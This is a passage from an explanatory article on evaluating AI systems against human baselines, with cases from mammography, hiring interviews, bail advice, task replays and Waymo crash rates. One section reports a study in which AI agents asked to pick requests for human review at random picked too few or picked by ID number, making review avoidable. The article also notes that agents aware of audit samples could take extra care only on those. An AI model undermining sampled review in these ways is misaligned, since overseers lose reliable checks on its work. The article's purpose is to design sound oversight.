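The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading led to many more interval cancers, and the protocol allowed a rate up to 20% higher. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The trial does not establish that interval cancers fell, because the difference could be anything from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000 women, according to The ASCO Post.

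The rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence than it looks. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it can rise without any fall in the number missed. If the AI group had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, the same as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, so roughly two-thirds of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening.

Whether finding more cancers is good depends on which cancers they were. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found nearly 8 per 1,000 women in the AI group and fewer than 7 in the control group. Some of the gap may be chance, and some may be cancers that doctors will find in the control group at a later screening. The rest would be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three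 reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Using AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so even an equal rate of interval cancers would be a useful result for a hospital short of staff.

### AI job interviewers

Employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done in the job. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a trial with a firm that recruits people for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, based on the interview and a standardised test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports 67,056 randomised applications, including 53,660 in the two groups that could not choose their interviewer.

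Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people. The AI group also had 17% more applicants who were hired and stayed for at least a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, only 6% more stayed that long.

The 17% compares the randomly assigned groups, whereas the 6% compares only people whom recruiters had already selected, partly based on the interviews. Both figures depend on how many people get offers, much as a failure rate depends on the acceptance rate. Here offers rose by 12% and month-long stays by 17%, so extra offers probably don't explain the whole gain. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in productivity, but again only among people who got the job.

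Letting applicants choose is a poor substitute for assigning them at random. In the third group, which was offered the choice, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a person. If the firm had let everyone choose and then compared the results, it would probably have underrated the AI.

Evaluators should also keep every case in the group it was randomly assigned to. In this trial, 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and the agent had technical trouble in 7% of cases. Dropping those cases would leave only the AI interviews that went smoothly.

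Recruiters knew who had conducted each interview. After AI interviews, they gave higher interview scores and relied more on language tests in hiring decisions than they did after their own interviews. The trial therefore measures the effect of the whole new process, including recruiters' reactions, so the gain may not come entirely from better interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also warns that results from one provider, labour market and type of job may not apply to others.

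An evaluator can isolate the effect of the AI's information by keeping the candidates the same. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,108 of 4,323 invited applicants completed an AI interview. The researchers then varied only whether recruiters saw the AI's report on these candidates. Comparing these candidates with applicants who skipped the interview would have been unfair, because people willing to answer questions for 30 to 40 minutes may want the job more.

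### Randomising the advice

Where the law requires a human to decide, an evaluator can still randomise whether that person sees the AI's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this in Dane County. Their data cover the 943 hearings without a recommendation described earlier and another 948 in which the judge saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

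Their framework relies on randomisation and two further conditions. The advice must affect the defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This condition could fail if the judge told defendants about their scores. Advice in one case must also not affect decisions in other cases. A judge who learns from the tool might decide later cases differently even without it, which would make the advice look less influential than it is. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this condition more plausible.

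In the notation used so far, D = 1 means release without cash bail, and Y = 1 means that the person would miss court or commit a crime if released that way. Each group's records contain its bad releases, P(D = 1, Y = 1). They do not show how many people given cash bail would have behaved well. But the share of such people among all defendants should be the same in both groups, whatever the judge does with them:

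P(D = 1, Y = 0 | advice) + P(D = 0, Y = 0 | advice) = P(D = 1, Y = 0 | no advice) + P(D = 0, Y = 0 | no advice)

Rearranging puts the unknown quantities on one side:

P(D = 0, Y = 0 | advice) − P(D = 0, Y = 0 | no advice) = P(D = 1, Y = 0 | no advice) − P(D = 1, Y = 0 | advice)

This is the same subtraction as in the lending trial. Suppose that in 1,000 hearings without advice the judge releases 700 people, of whom 560 behave well. In 1,000 hearings with advice, the judge releases 720, of whom 584 behave well. Releases that end badly fall from 140 to 136, and 24 fewer people are given cash bail unnecessarily, though we don't know how many were in either group. The 2025 journal version by Ben-Michael and colleagues reverses a sign in this subtraction, but its theorem is correct.

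No group in the trial had the tool decide alone, so we can only put bounds on how well it would have performed. The next table compares its recommendations with the judge's decisions.

| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both release | 510 | 543 |
| Only the judge releases | 195 | 162 |
| Only the tool would release | 89 | 70 |
| Both choose cash bail | 149 | 173 |

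As before, only the missing outcomes in the third row matter. Seeing the advice raised the judge's agreement with the tool from about 70% to 76%, and so reduced third-row cases from 9.4% of hearings to 7.4%. Since the random draw made the two groups alike, the true figure must fall within both groups' bounds, as it did with the strict and lenient reviewers. Each unknown case is an error for either the tool or the judge, so 7.4% of hearings can leave the difference in total errors uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points. An evaluator can narrow this range by calculating the bounds separately for different kinds of defendant.

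Showing the judge the tool's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, and its total error rate for new violent crime was clearly higher than the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how bad unnecessary cash bail must be for the judge to be the better choice. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a release followed by a missed date. At lower ratios the result was inconclusive, and the data did not favour the tool at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

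The same records can be used to test other systems that can make a recommendation for every old case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model much weaker than today's best, and it was also harsher than the judge. They present these results, which are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases, as an illustration of the method.

The framework also defines a correct decision only by what the person would do if released without cash bail. Some people would commit a crime even if they had to pay bail. Requiring it from them prevents nothing, but the framework counts that as a correct decision.

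### What judges do with the scores

The Dane County result seems to conflict with Angelova and colleagues' finding that 90% of judges in another American city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. One difference is that Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, which tests how well each ranks defendants. The Dane County tool was stricter than the judge. In the 943 hearings without advice, it would have required cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge did so in 25%. Much of the tool's poor result may therefore come from a formula that was too strict.

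The researchers found that overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The study was not a randomised trial of advice, and the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved by extending the trend across strict and lenient judges. Other methods gave similar results.

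The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar records. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and money problems, while the less accurate judges put more weight on characteristics such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release. An average over all judges would hide this variation, so a trial of advice should report results for each decision maker when there are enough cases.

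Advice can also change decisions without improving outcomes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing people for non-violent felonies. People who scored just low enough to be recommended for a sentence without prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But when the researchers compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after Virginia introduced the scores, they found no overall change in incarceration and no robust fall in reoffending.

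This is partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the scores rated as high-risk. Judges have traditionally considered young people less blameworthy, so they may have been pursuing a different aim rather than misjudging risk. If judges had followed the scores in full, young people's chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. Judges also used the scores less over time, so a trial that lasts only a few weeks could measure a reaction to new advice that later fades.

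### Accepting a few refusals at random

None of these trials shows how the refused cases would have turned out. A lender can find out directly by accepting a few of them. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications in the same proportions as in the original example. The AI would approve 1,000 people whom the officer refused, and it causes fewer defaults than the officer if fewer than 190 of them would default. The lender picks 200 of the 1,000 at random and lends to them, and 16 default. The estimate for all 1,000 is 80 defaults, with a 95% interval from about 40 to 120, all below 190, so the AI is safer. The lender takes on 16 bad loans but no longer has to rely on assumptions about what the officer saw in interviews.

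The lender doesn't have to give every refused applicant the same chance. It might accept 20% of borderline cases and 2% of riskier ones, as long as it weights the results to match. The lender could also limit losses by offering smaller loans, but people may find it easier to repay £200 than £2,000.

How hard it is to justify randomising cases depends on who would suffer from a failure. A lender can absorb a bad loan, though default may also hurt the borrower. If a court randomly released defendants whom a judge considered dangerous, the victims of any new crimes would never have agreed to take part. There is a case for random release, because a defendant's freedom already depends partly on which judge is on duty, and without evidence a court may go on jailing harmless people indefinitely. But it needs a stronger justification than the existing differences between judges, because strict and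 lenient judges both try to decide each case correctly, while a random draw deliberately sets their decision aside.

A reasonable limit is to randomise only cases where competent people disagree and nobody has a specific reason to expect serious harm. In the loan example, that means applicants whom the AI or a second officer would approve. The draw should only turn refusals into approvals, since refusing someone who has already qualified would harm that person for the sake of the data. People outside the firm should approve the plan, and the firm should compensate customers for any losses the plan causes them. For bail or dangerous medicines, bounds or randomised advice will usually be better.

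### Redoing a sample of finished cases

Sometimes one party can redo the other's work without affecting anyone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how Google's system reread 115,973 old British mammograms. The study used 39 months of later records to identify missed cancers. The system found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%, but the system also wrongly flagged slightly more women without cancer. These percentages aren't comparable with the Swedish ones, partly because more late cancers count as misses when the follow-up is longer.

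The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the system's threshold for flagging a mammogram needed adjusting. Good results on old cases may therefore not hold when the AI is first used in patient care.

Having an engineer redo a week's programming takes far more work than having an AI reread an image. Khosravi and Huo's paper, published in September 2026, proposes a way to choose which tasks to repeat. It is meant for firms that already have a person and an agent working together and want to know whether the pair does better than either would alone. The method gives each task one probability of being redone by a human alone and another of being redone by the agent alone. Separate random draws decide which repeats take place, so a task may get both, one or neither.

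The firm first runs a small pilot, trying all three arrangements on every task. It uses the results to train a model that predicts how the person or agent would do alone. A replay is more likely when this prediction is unreliable, the comparison is close, or the replay is cheap. The probability follows a square-root rule, so a replay that costs four times as much is half as likely, other things being equal.

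For each task, the estimated gain over one of the alternatives is:

pair's result − predicted result − (R / q) × (actual result − predicted result)

Here q is the probability of a replay, and R is 1 if it took place and 0 if not. Suppose the pair succeeded (1), the model predicted 0.7 for the agent alone, and q was 0.2. If the agent alone would have failed (0), the true gain is 1. Without a replay, the estimate is 1 - 0.7 = 0.3. With a replay, it is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.8. A single estimate is meaningless on its own, but the estimate is 0.3 with probability 0.8 and 3.8 with probability 0.2, so its average is 1. The method is right on average even if the predictions are bad, although bad predictions make the estimates noisier.

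The firm keeps the pair only if the lower confidence limit for the pair's gain over each alternative is above a level set in advance. Khosravi and Huo prove that their rule makes the harder of the two comparisons as easy as possible to settle within the budget, given accurate estimates from a pilot, which costs extra. They tested the rule on artificial data and on partly artificial data based on a study of chest X-rays. It worked best when one comparison was much harder than the other, and could do worse than a simpler method when the two were about equally hard.

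Repeating a task gives a fair comparison only if whoever repeats it has the same information and tools as whoever did it first, and hasn't seen the first result. An agent can fix the same bug in a fresh copy of the code, but it can't negotiate again with a customer who has already received a refund.

### Making the draw outside the agent

An agent told to pick cases for review at random may pick too few. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (October 2026) asked four models to send about 1% of customer requests to a human, chosen at random and regardless of content. In one test with 1,008 requests, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose none, Claude Sonnet 5 chose two and GPT-6 Luna chose four.

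GPT-6 Sol chose nine, which looks right, but its choices depended heavily on the requests' ID numbers. In a repeat with 1,008 new requests, it selected 17 of the 18 whose ID numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range and none of the other 990. Anyone who knew this and could choose a request's ID number could avoid review. Some ID numbers begin with the time of creation, so requests from the same day have similar numbers. Given 48 requests numbered in one such format, GPT-6 Sol selected 37 when asked for 1% and none when asked for 0.5%.

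Better instructions did not solve the problem. When Ezaki and colleagues told the models not to use any field of the request, the models selected nothing. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, each of the four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. But only six of those numbers called for a review, so the test is weak evidence of how reliably models act on rare draws.

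To weight the results, an evaluator needs to know each case's probability of selection, which isn't possible if the agent selects cases by an unknown rule. Ordinary software should make the draw when the case arrives, using random numbers that neither the agent nor the customer can predict. It should record the probability and the result, then send the case where the draw assigns it. When finished work is sampled for review, the agent shouldn't know which cases are in the sample, so that it can't take more care with them.

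### Deciding when to stop

A trial should end early if the AI is clearly doing harm, but repeated checks produce false alarms. An evaluator who tests ten times at the usual 5% level and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of declaring a difference when none exists. The evaluator should therefore fix the number of checks in advance and require much stronger evidence at the early ones, such as a p-value below 0.001 before declaring the AI safer. Weaker evidence can justify a pause, because wrongly pausing a good agent for a week usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous one running.

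A simple count may be enough for grave errors. Suppose the refund clerks send 1 payment in 1,000 to the wrong account. The shop could pause the trial if the agent makes four or more such errors in its first 1,000 decisions. An agent as good as the clerks would trigger the pause only about 2% of the time, while one that made five times as many errors would trigger it about 73% of the time. The shop has to check the accounts promptly for this to work, because customers may take weeks to complain.

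Some harms appear too late for any such rule. The Swedish trial recruited women for 20 months, and interval cancers can take two years to emerge. Its interim safety analysis therefore compared the number of cancers found at screening among the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI had found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group, so there was no sign of a drop in detection. But detection at screening was only a substitute for the outcome that mattered, the number of interval cancers. The final count of those came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined.

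## Building a human baseline for the cases the AI takes: driverless taxis

Nobody randomly assigns passengers to driverless taxis or human drivers, so analysts have to use ordinary traffic records to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on the same trips. The fullest public record comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its taxis and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. An injury crash is one that hurts anybody, inside or outside the vehicle, whoever was at fault. The human figure needs more checking because it is an estimate, while the taxi figure comes from counting crashes and miles.

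### Reweighting the human rate

The usual method divides driving into cells, such as districts or times of day, and finds the human crash rate in each. It then averages those rates, using the AI's mileage as the weights. If h_s is the number of human crashes per million miles in cell s, and a_s is the number of miles the AI drove there, then

human baseline = Σ(a_s × h_s) / Σ a_s

This is the crash rate people would have had if they had driven where and when the AI did and crashed as often as people normally do there. The next table applies the formula to Waymo's five areas, using crash counts calculated from the published rates.

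| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Expected from people | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 |
| All | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected crashes, so an error in its baseline would matter most. If the true human crash rate there were half of 6.71, Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 82% to 76%. For the taxis to be no safer than people, the whole baseline would have to be 5.6 times too high.

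### Streets and hours within a city

Each city's rate in the table is itself a weighted average, because some streets are much more dangerous than others. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) divided three counties into squares of about 1.3 square kilometres and compared Waymo's mileage in each with human mileage and crashes. Waymo drove more in busy commercial districts, and weighting the squares by its mileage raised the human rate of injury crashes by 38% in San Francisco, 19% in the Phoenix area and 34% in Los Angeles.

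The researchers work for Waymo, and a higher baseline makes their employer look better. But the adjustment can also lower the baseline, as it did when Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco kept mostly to the quiet Sunset neighbourhood. Waymo publishes its mileage for each square, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

The same paper tried adjusting for time of day in San Francisco, using traffic figures from 2016.

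| Time | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Human injury crash rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.16 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.68 |
| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.99 |
| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 1.04 |
| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.16 |

Weighting the last column by Waymo's shares gives 1.05, so people driving at Waymo's hours would have had about 5% more injury crashes per mile. This probably understates the difference, because the last row combines the early evening with the hours when bars close.

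*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a 2026 study also by Waymo staff (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), used more detailed traffic counts. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. Compared with that baseline, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, 86% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off and 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death over 127 million miles.

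If we use these figures to undo the adjustment for place and time, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to somewhere between 69% and 75%. Most of the reduction therefore does not depend on the adjustment.

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* estimates that its driverless taxis had 359 fewer injury crashes than expected from the human baseline, and 189 of those avoided crashes would have been between 8 pm and 4 am. Human drivers are more often drunk or tired at those hours, so the taxis' advantage over a careful and competent driver is probably smaller.

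### What counts as a crash

Driverless car companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. Until June 2025, a federal order made the companies report almost any contact, including scrapes that few drivers would report to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. An amendment then moved the reporting threshold closer to the one for police reports, so Waymo (2025) had to adapt its data partway through the record. Comparing only injuries and airbag deployments avoids most of this problem, because companies had to report those throughout.

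People also fail to report many injury crashes to the police, 32% of them by the US road safety regulator's estimate. Waymo's analysts therefore divide the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the baseline would be about 2.6 instead of 3.8, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the human rates for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. People probably fail to report some of those too. If so, those human rates are too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

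Analysts can also easily confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A company counts a crash whenever one of its cars is in it, so the matching human figure is the number of crashed vehicles per mile. Across the United States in 2022, human drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst who used the first figure would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

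Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven relatively little. Crashes are less frequent on freeways than on city streets, so a company that counted its freeway miles but used a baseline for streets would look safer than it was. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives separate human crash rates for the two kinds of road.

Finally, Waymo excludes crashes in which its car was untouched or legally parked. Police databases don't count such vehicles either, so the exclusion makes Waymo's crash rate consistent with the human baseline. But if a taxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, neither figure includes the taxi's part in the crash. If driverless cars cause such collisions more often than people do, the comparison would miss that harm.

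### An outside check

Waymo's employees produced most of these baselines. Noah Goodall, an engineer who studies road safety, told Understanding AI (*Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*) that Waymo has been the best of the companies at this work. People who don't work for Waymo still need to check its results.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) corrected for under-reporting in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. They removed the driverless crashes that people would not have reported, instead of adding the crashes that people had failed to report. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of them.

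Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The human rate is an average across cities, weighted by how many miles people drive in each. Weighting by Waymo's mileage instead lowers the human rate to 3.84 and changes the reduction only slightly, to 67%.

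The two analyses also agree on injury crashes, although their rates are far apart:

| | Waymo's taxis, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

Teoh and colleagues report lower rates for both Waymo and human drivers because they count only injuries that were reported to the police or probably would have been. They also use data from whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figure includes Oakland, and they don't adjust for differences in streets or time of day. Their 81% reduction is based on 14 Waymo crashes. Another seven crashes have no record of injury severity, and if all seven caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72%.

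The biggest weakness is the subjective judgment of whether someone would have called the police. The researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo, and at least two of the three had to agree on each case or settle it by discussion. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer "on a limited scale" and that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

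### Small numbers, and the result in Texas

Some press coverage of the study focused on Austin, the only one of its four cities where Waymo did worse than people. Lewinsky, in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, reported that Waymo's crash rate there was 4% higher than people's. He mentioned that the sample was small but not how small. According to Teoh and colleagues' appendix, Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles in Austin without a driver and had two crashes, while people would have had 1.93 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than people's instead of 4% higher.

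To judge such small counts, analysts usually assume that crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate. The count then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is μ, the chance of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

This formula gives the range of averages that could reasonably have produced the count. For two crashes, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.93, so Waymo's true rate in Austin could have been anywhere from 87% lower than theirs to nearly four times as high. The study therefore provided almost no evidence about whether Waymo was safer than human drivers in Austin. Waymo later reported 11 injury crashes over 21 million miles there, compared with the 68 expected from human drivers.

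The same calculation gives a firm answer for serious crashes, even though there were only a few, because many more would be expected at the human rate. Waymo recorded three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone in 271.3 million miles. It puts this at 94.8% below the human rate, which implies about 58 expected crashes. The interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so Waymo's rate is between 85% and 99% lower than the baseline. If the taxis were only as safe as people, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes would be less than one in a billion billion.

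Some serious crashes may still be missing from the count, because Waymo confirms them from police reports and lists a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Figures to December 2025, from an earlier version of Waymo's safety page, also imply three serious crashes, with about 38 expected. So the first half of 2026 added about 20 expected crashes and no recorded ones. Waymo may have had no serious crashes in those six months, or some police reports may not have arrived. Even if the total doubled to six, the rate would be about 90% below the baseline.

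A count of zero needs particular care. If each of n trials has a chance p of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so zero failures in n trials still allows a failure rate of up to about 3/n. Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three areas, but the evidence behind each is very different:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes | Highest plausible rate, 3/n | Human rate |
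|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo is clearly better than the baseline. The result for Austin is borderline, and a slightly stricter test (a two-sided 95% interval, which replaces the 3 with 3.7) would be inconclusive. In Atlanta, the taxis could be more dangerous than human drivers and still have had no serious crash.

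Deaths are even harder to compare. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion human miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. Zero or one for Waymo would be good evidence of a lower rate, but two could easily be luck. If the taxis really halve the risk of a fatal crash, an evaluator would need roughly 1.2 billion miles, more than four times the present record, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Waymo includes deaths among the serious crashes but does not compare them separately, because it considers the mileage too low.

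The human rate of fatal crashes also varies by place and time. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found a rate 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. Across the 50 urban areas they studied, the rate was 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as in weekday daytimes. An unsuitable baseline could therefore distort a comparison as much as chance does.

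### Insurance claims and types of crash

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Other people made nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. These rates were 88% and 92% below those for human drivers, which implies that human drivers would have drawn about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be as low as about 71%. When the study compared Waymo only with people driving recent models, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so older human-driven cars explain little of the difference.

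Most other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, using federal reports from all operators and a national sample of police-reported crashes. (ADS stands for automated driving system.) The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas human drivers did both equally often.

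These results are consistent with the lower rates that Waymo reports for the same types of crash, but they can't establish that driverless cars are safer. Suppose a company's cars had as many turning crashes per mile as human drivers and three times as many of every other kind. Turning crashes would then be a smaller share of the company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, even though its cars were more dangerous.

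Jang also measures how much empty cars lower the injury figures. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no one inside, so fewer people were at risk. Injuries occurred in 28% of all driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with someone in the car and 66% of human crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. If we scale up Waymo's 183 injury crashes as though every taxi had been occupied, the total rises to about 285 and the reduction falls from 82% to 72%. This estimate is rough, because trips with passengers may differ from trips without them. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%.

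Whether to make this correction depends on the question. An empty driverless taxi has nobody inside who could be hurt. A city interested in total injuries should count that benefit, but someone who wants to know how well the software drives should exclude it.

Waymo has about 59% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even if we assume that every taxi was occupied and drop the correction for under-reporting.

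### What reweighting cannot remove

Reweighting matches the AI's cases to the human ones only on the features that define the cells. Two drivers in the same square kilometre at the same hour may be on different streets, or one may be stopping to pick up a passenger. Waymo suspends service in very heavy rain and fog, while some people keep driving. *Dynamic Benchmarks* notes that such weather is rare in the cities studied, but that nobody has the human mileage data needed to adjust for it.

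As with refused loans, the best response is to calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to cancel the result. For injury crashes, people on Waymo's exact trips would have to crash 5.6 times less often than people usually do in the same neighbourhoods. The known adjustments for place and time raised the baseline rather than lowering it, and by a factor of at most 1.71, so a hidden factor of 5.6 in the other direction is hard to believe. A hidden factor of 1.25 would be enough to cancel a 20% reduction, so a baseline of this quality could not support such a small claim.

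Reweighting also doesn't change which humans are in the baseline. Waymo compares its taxis with everyone who drives in the area, including drunk and distracted drivers. The people whose work it takes over are mainly taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but Waymo says no public figures for them cover all the outcomes and cities it studies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found some for San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human ride-hailing drivers. Cruise, a rival that has since stopped operating driverless cars, had a much higher rate than those drivers, so one company's good record is weak evidence about another's safety.

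It may not carry over to a new city either. Jang's insurance model estimates the risk in each of Waymo's existing cities by giving that city's own record a weight of only 12% to 46% and taking the rest from the overall pattern. Quartz (2026) reports a similar concern among analysts, who note that the taxis drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Crash rates per mile also don't account for how many miles are driven. Fitzgerald (2026) objects that robotaxis add traffic and that public transport is much safer than any car. Waymo replies that total traffic would have to grow by over 80% before its taxis caused a net increase in crashes. That is the wrong test, because the effect on crashes depends on which trips the taxis replace. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, so it could drive up to 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it removes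 without increasing injury crashes. But a trip that replaces a bus ride removes no human-driven miles, so we would need to know how passengers would have travelled without Waymo.

### Doing the same for an office agent

The same method works for office agents if the employer kept the right records. In the support company from the first example, staff failed on 1% of easy tickets and 6% of hard ones, or 2% overall. Suppose an agent now handles 7,000 easy tickets and 500 hard ones a month and fails on 150. The staff would have failed on 100 of those tickets, 70 easy and 30 hard. The agent therefore causes 50% more failures than the staff would have, even though its overall failure rate is also 2%.

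Then suppose an audit shows that the old log contained only two-thirds of the staff's failures, because people fixed mistakes without reporting them or never noticed them. The baseline rises from 100 failures to 150, so the agent is exactly as good as the staff. Under-reporting may well be worse in offices than on roads, where a damaged car is hard to hide. So before the agent arrives, the employer should have someone recheck a random sample of the staff's finished work, and later check the agent's work the same way.

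Difficulty is also harder to record than location, because somebody has to judge whether a ticket is hard. If the agent does the sorting, it may label a ticket as hard because it failed on it, which raises the baseline and makes the agent look better. The employer should apply one fixed rule to old and new tickets, using only what was known when each ticket arrived. The human records must also include enough tickets of every kind the agent handles, because a kind that humans never handled has no human rate to reweight.

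For outsiders to check the result, companies would have to publish more than most do now. Teoh and colleagues' recommendations for driverless cars adapt easily to other AI agents. Companies should publish a single up-to-date entry for each incident, recording whether the AI or a person was in control just before it and rating its severity on the same scale as people's mistakes. They should also publish the number of cases handled each month, broken down by type of work. Written accounts are a poor substitute for such data. Jang used a language model to classify the operators' crash descriptions, and it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. He attributes this to the way operators framed their accounts.

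Measuring rare errors takes large samples here too. If clerks send 1 payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, an agent must make 3,000 payments without such an error before we can say it is probably no worse. This assumes that errors happen independently, but one faulty instruction could misdirect 500 payments in an afternoon, even after a month without errors. The evaluator should therefore count distinct causes as well as errors, and start a new count when the software changes.

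## When the agent hands its hard cases to people

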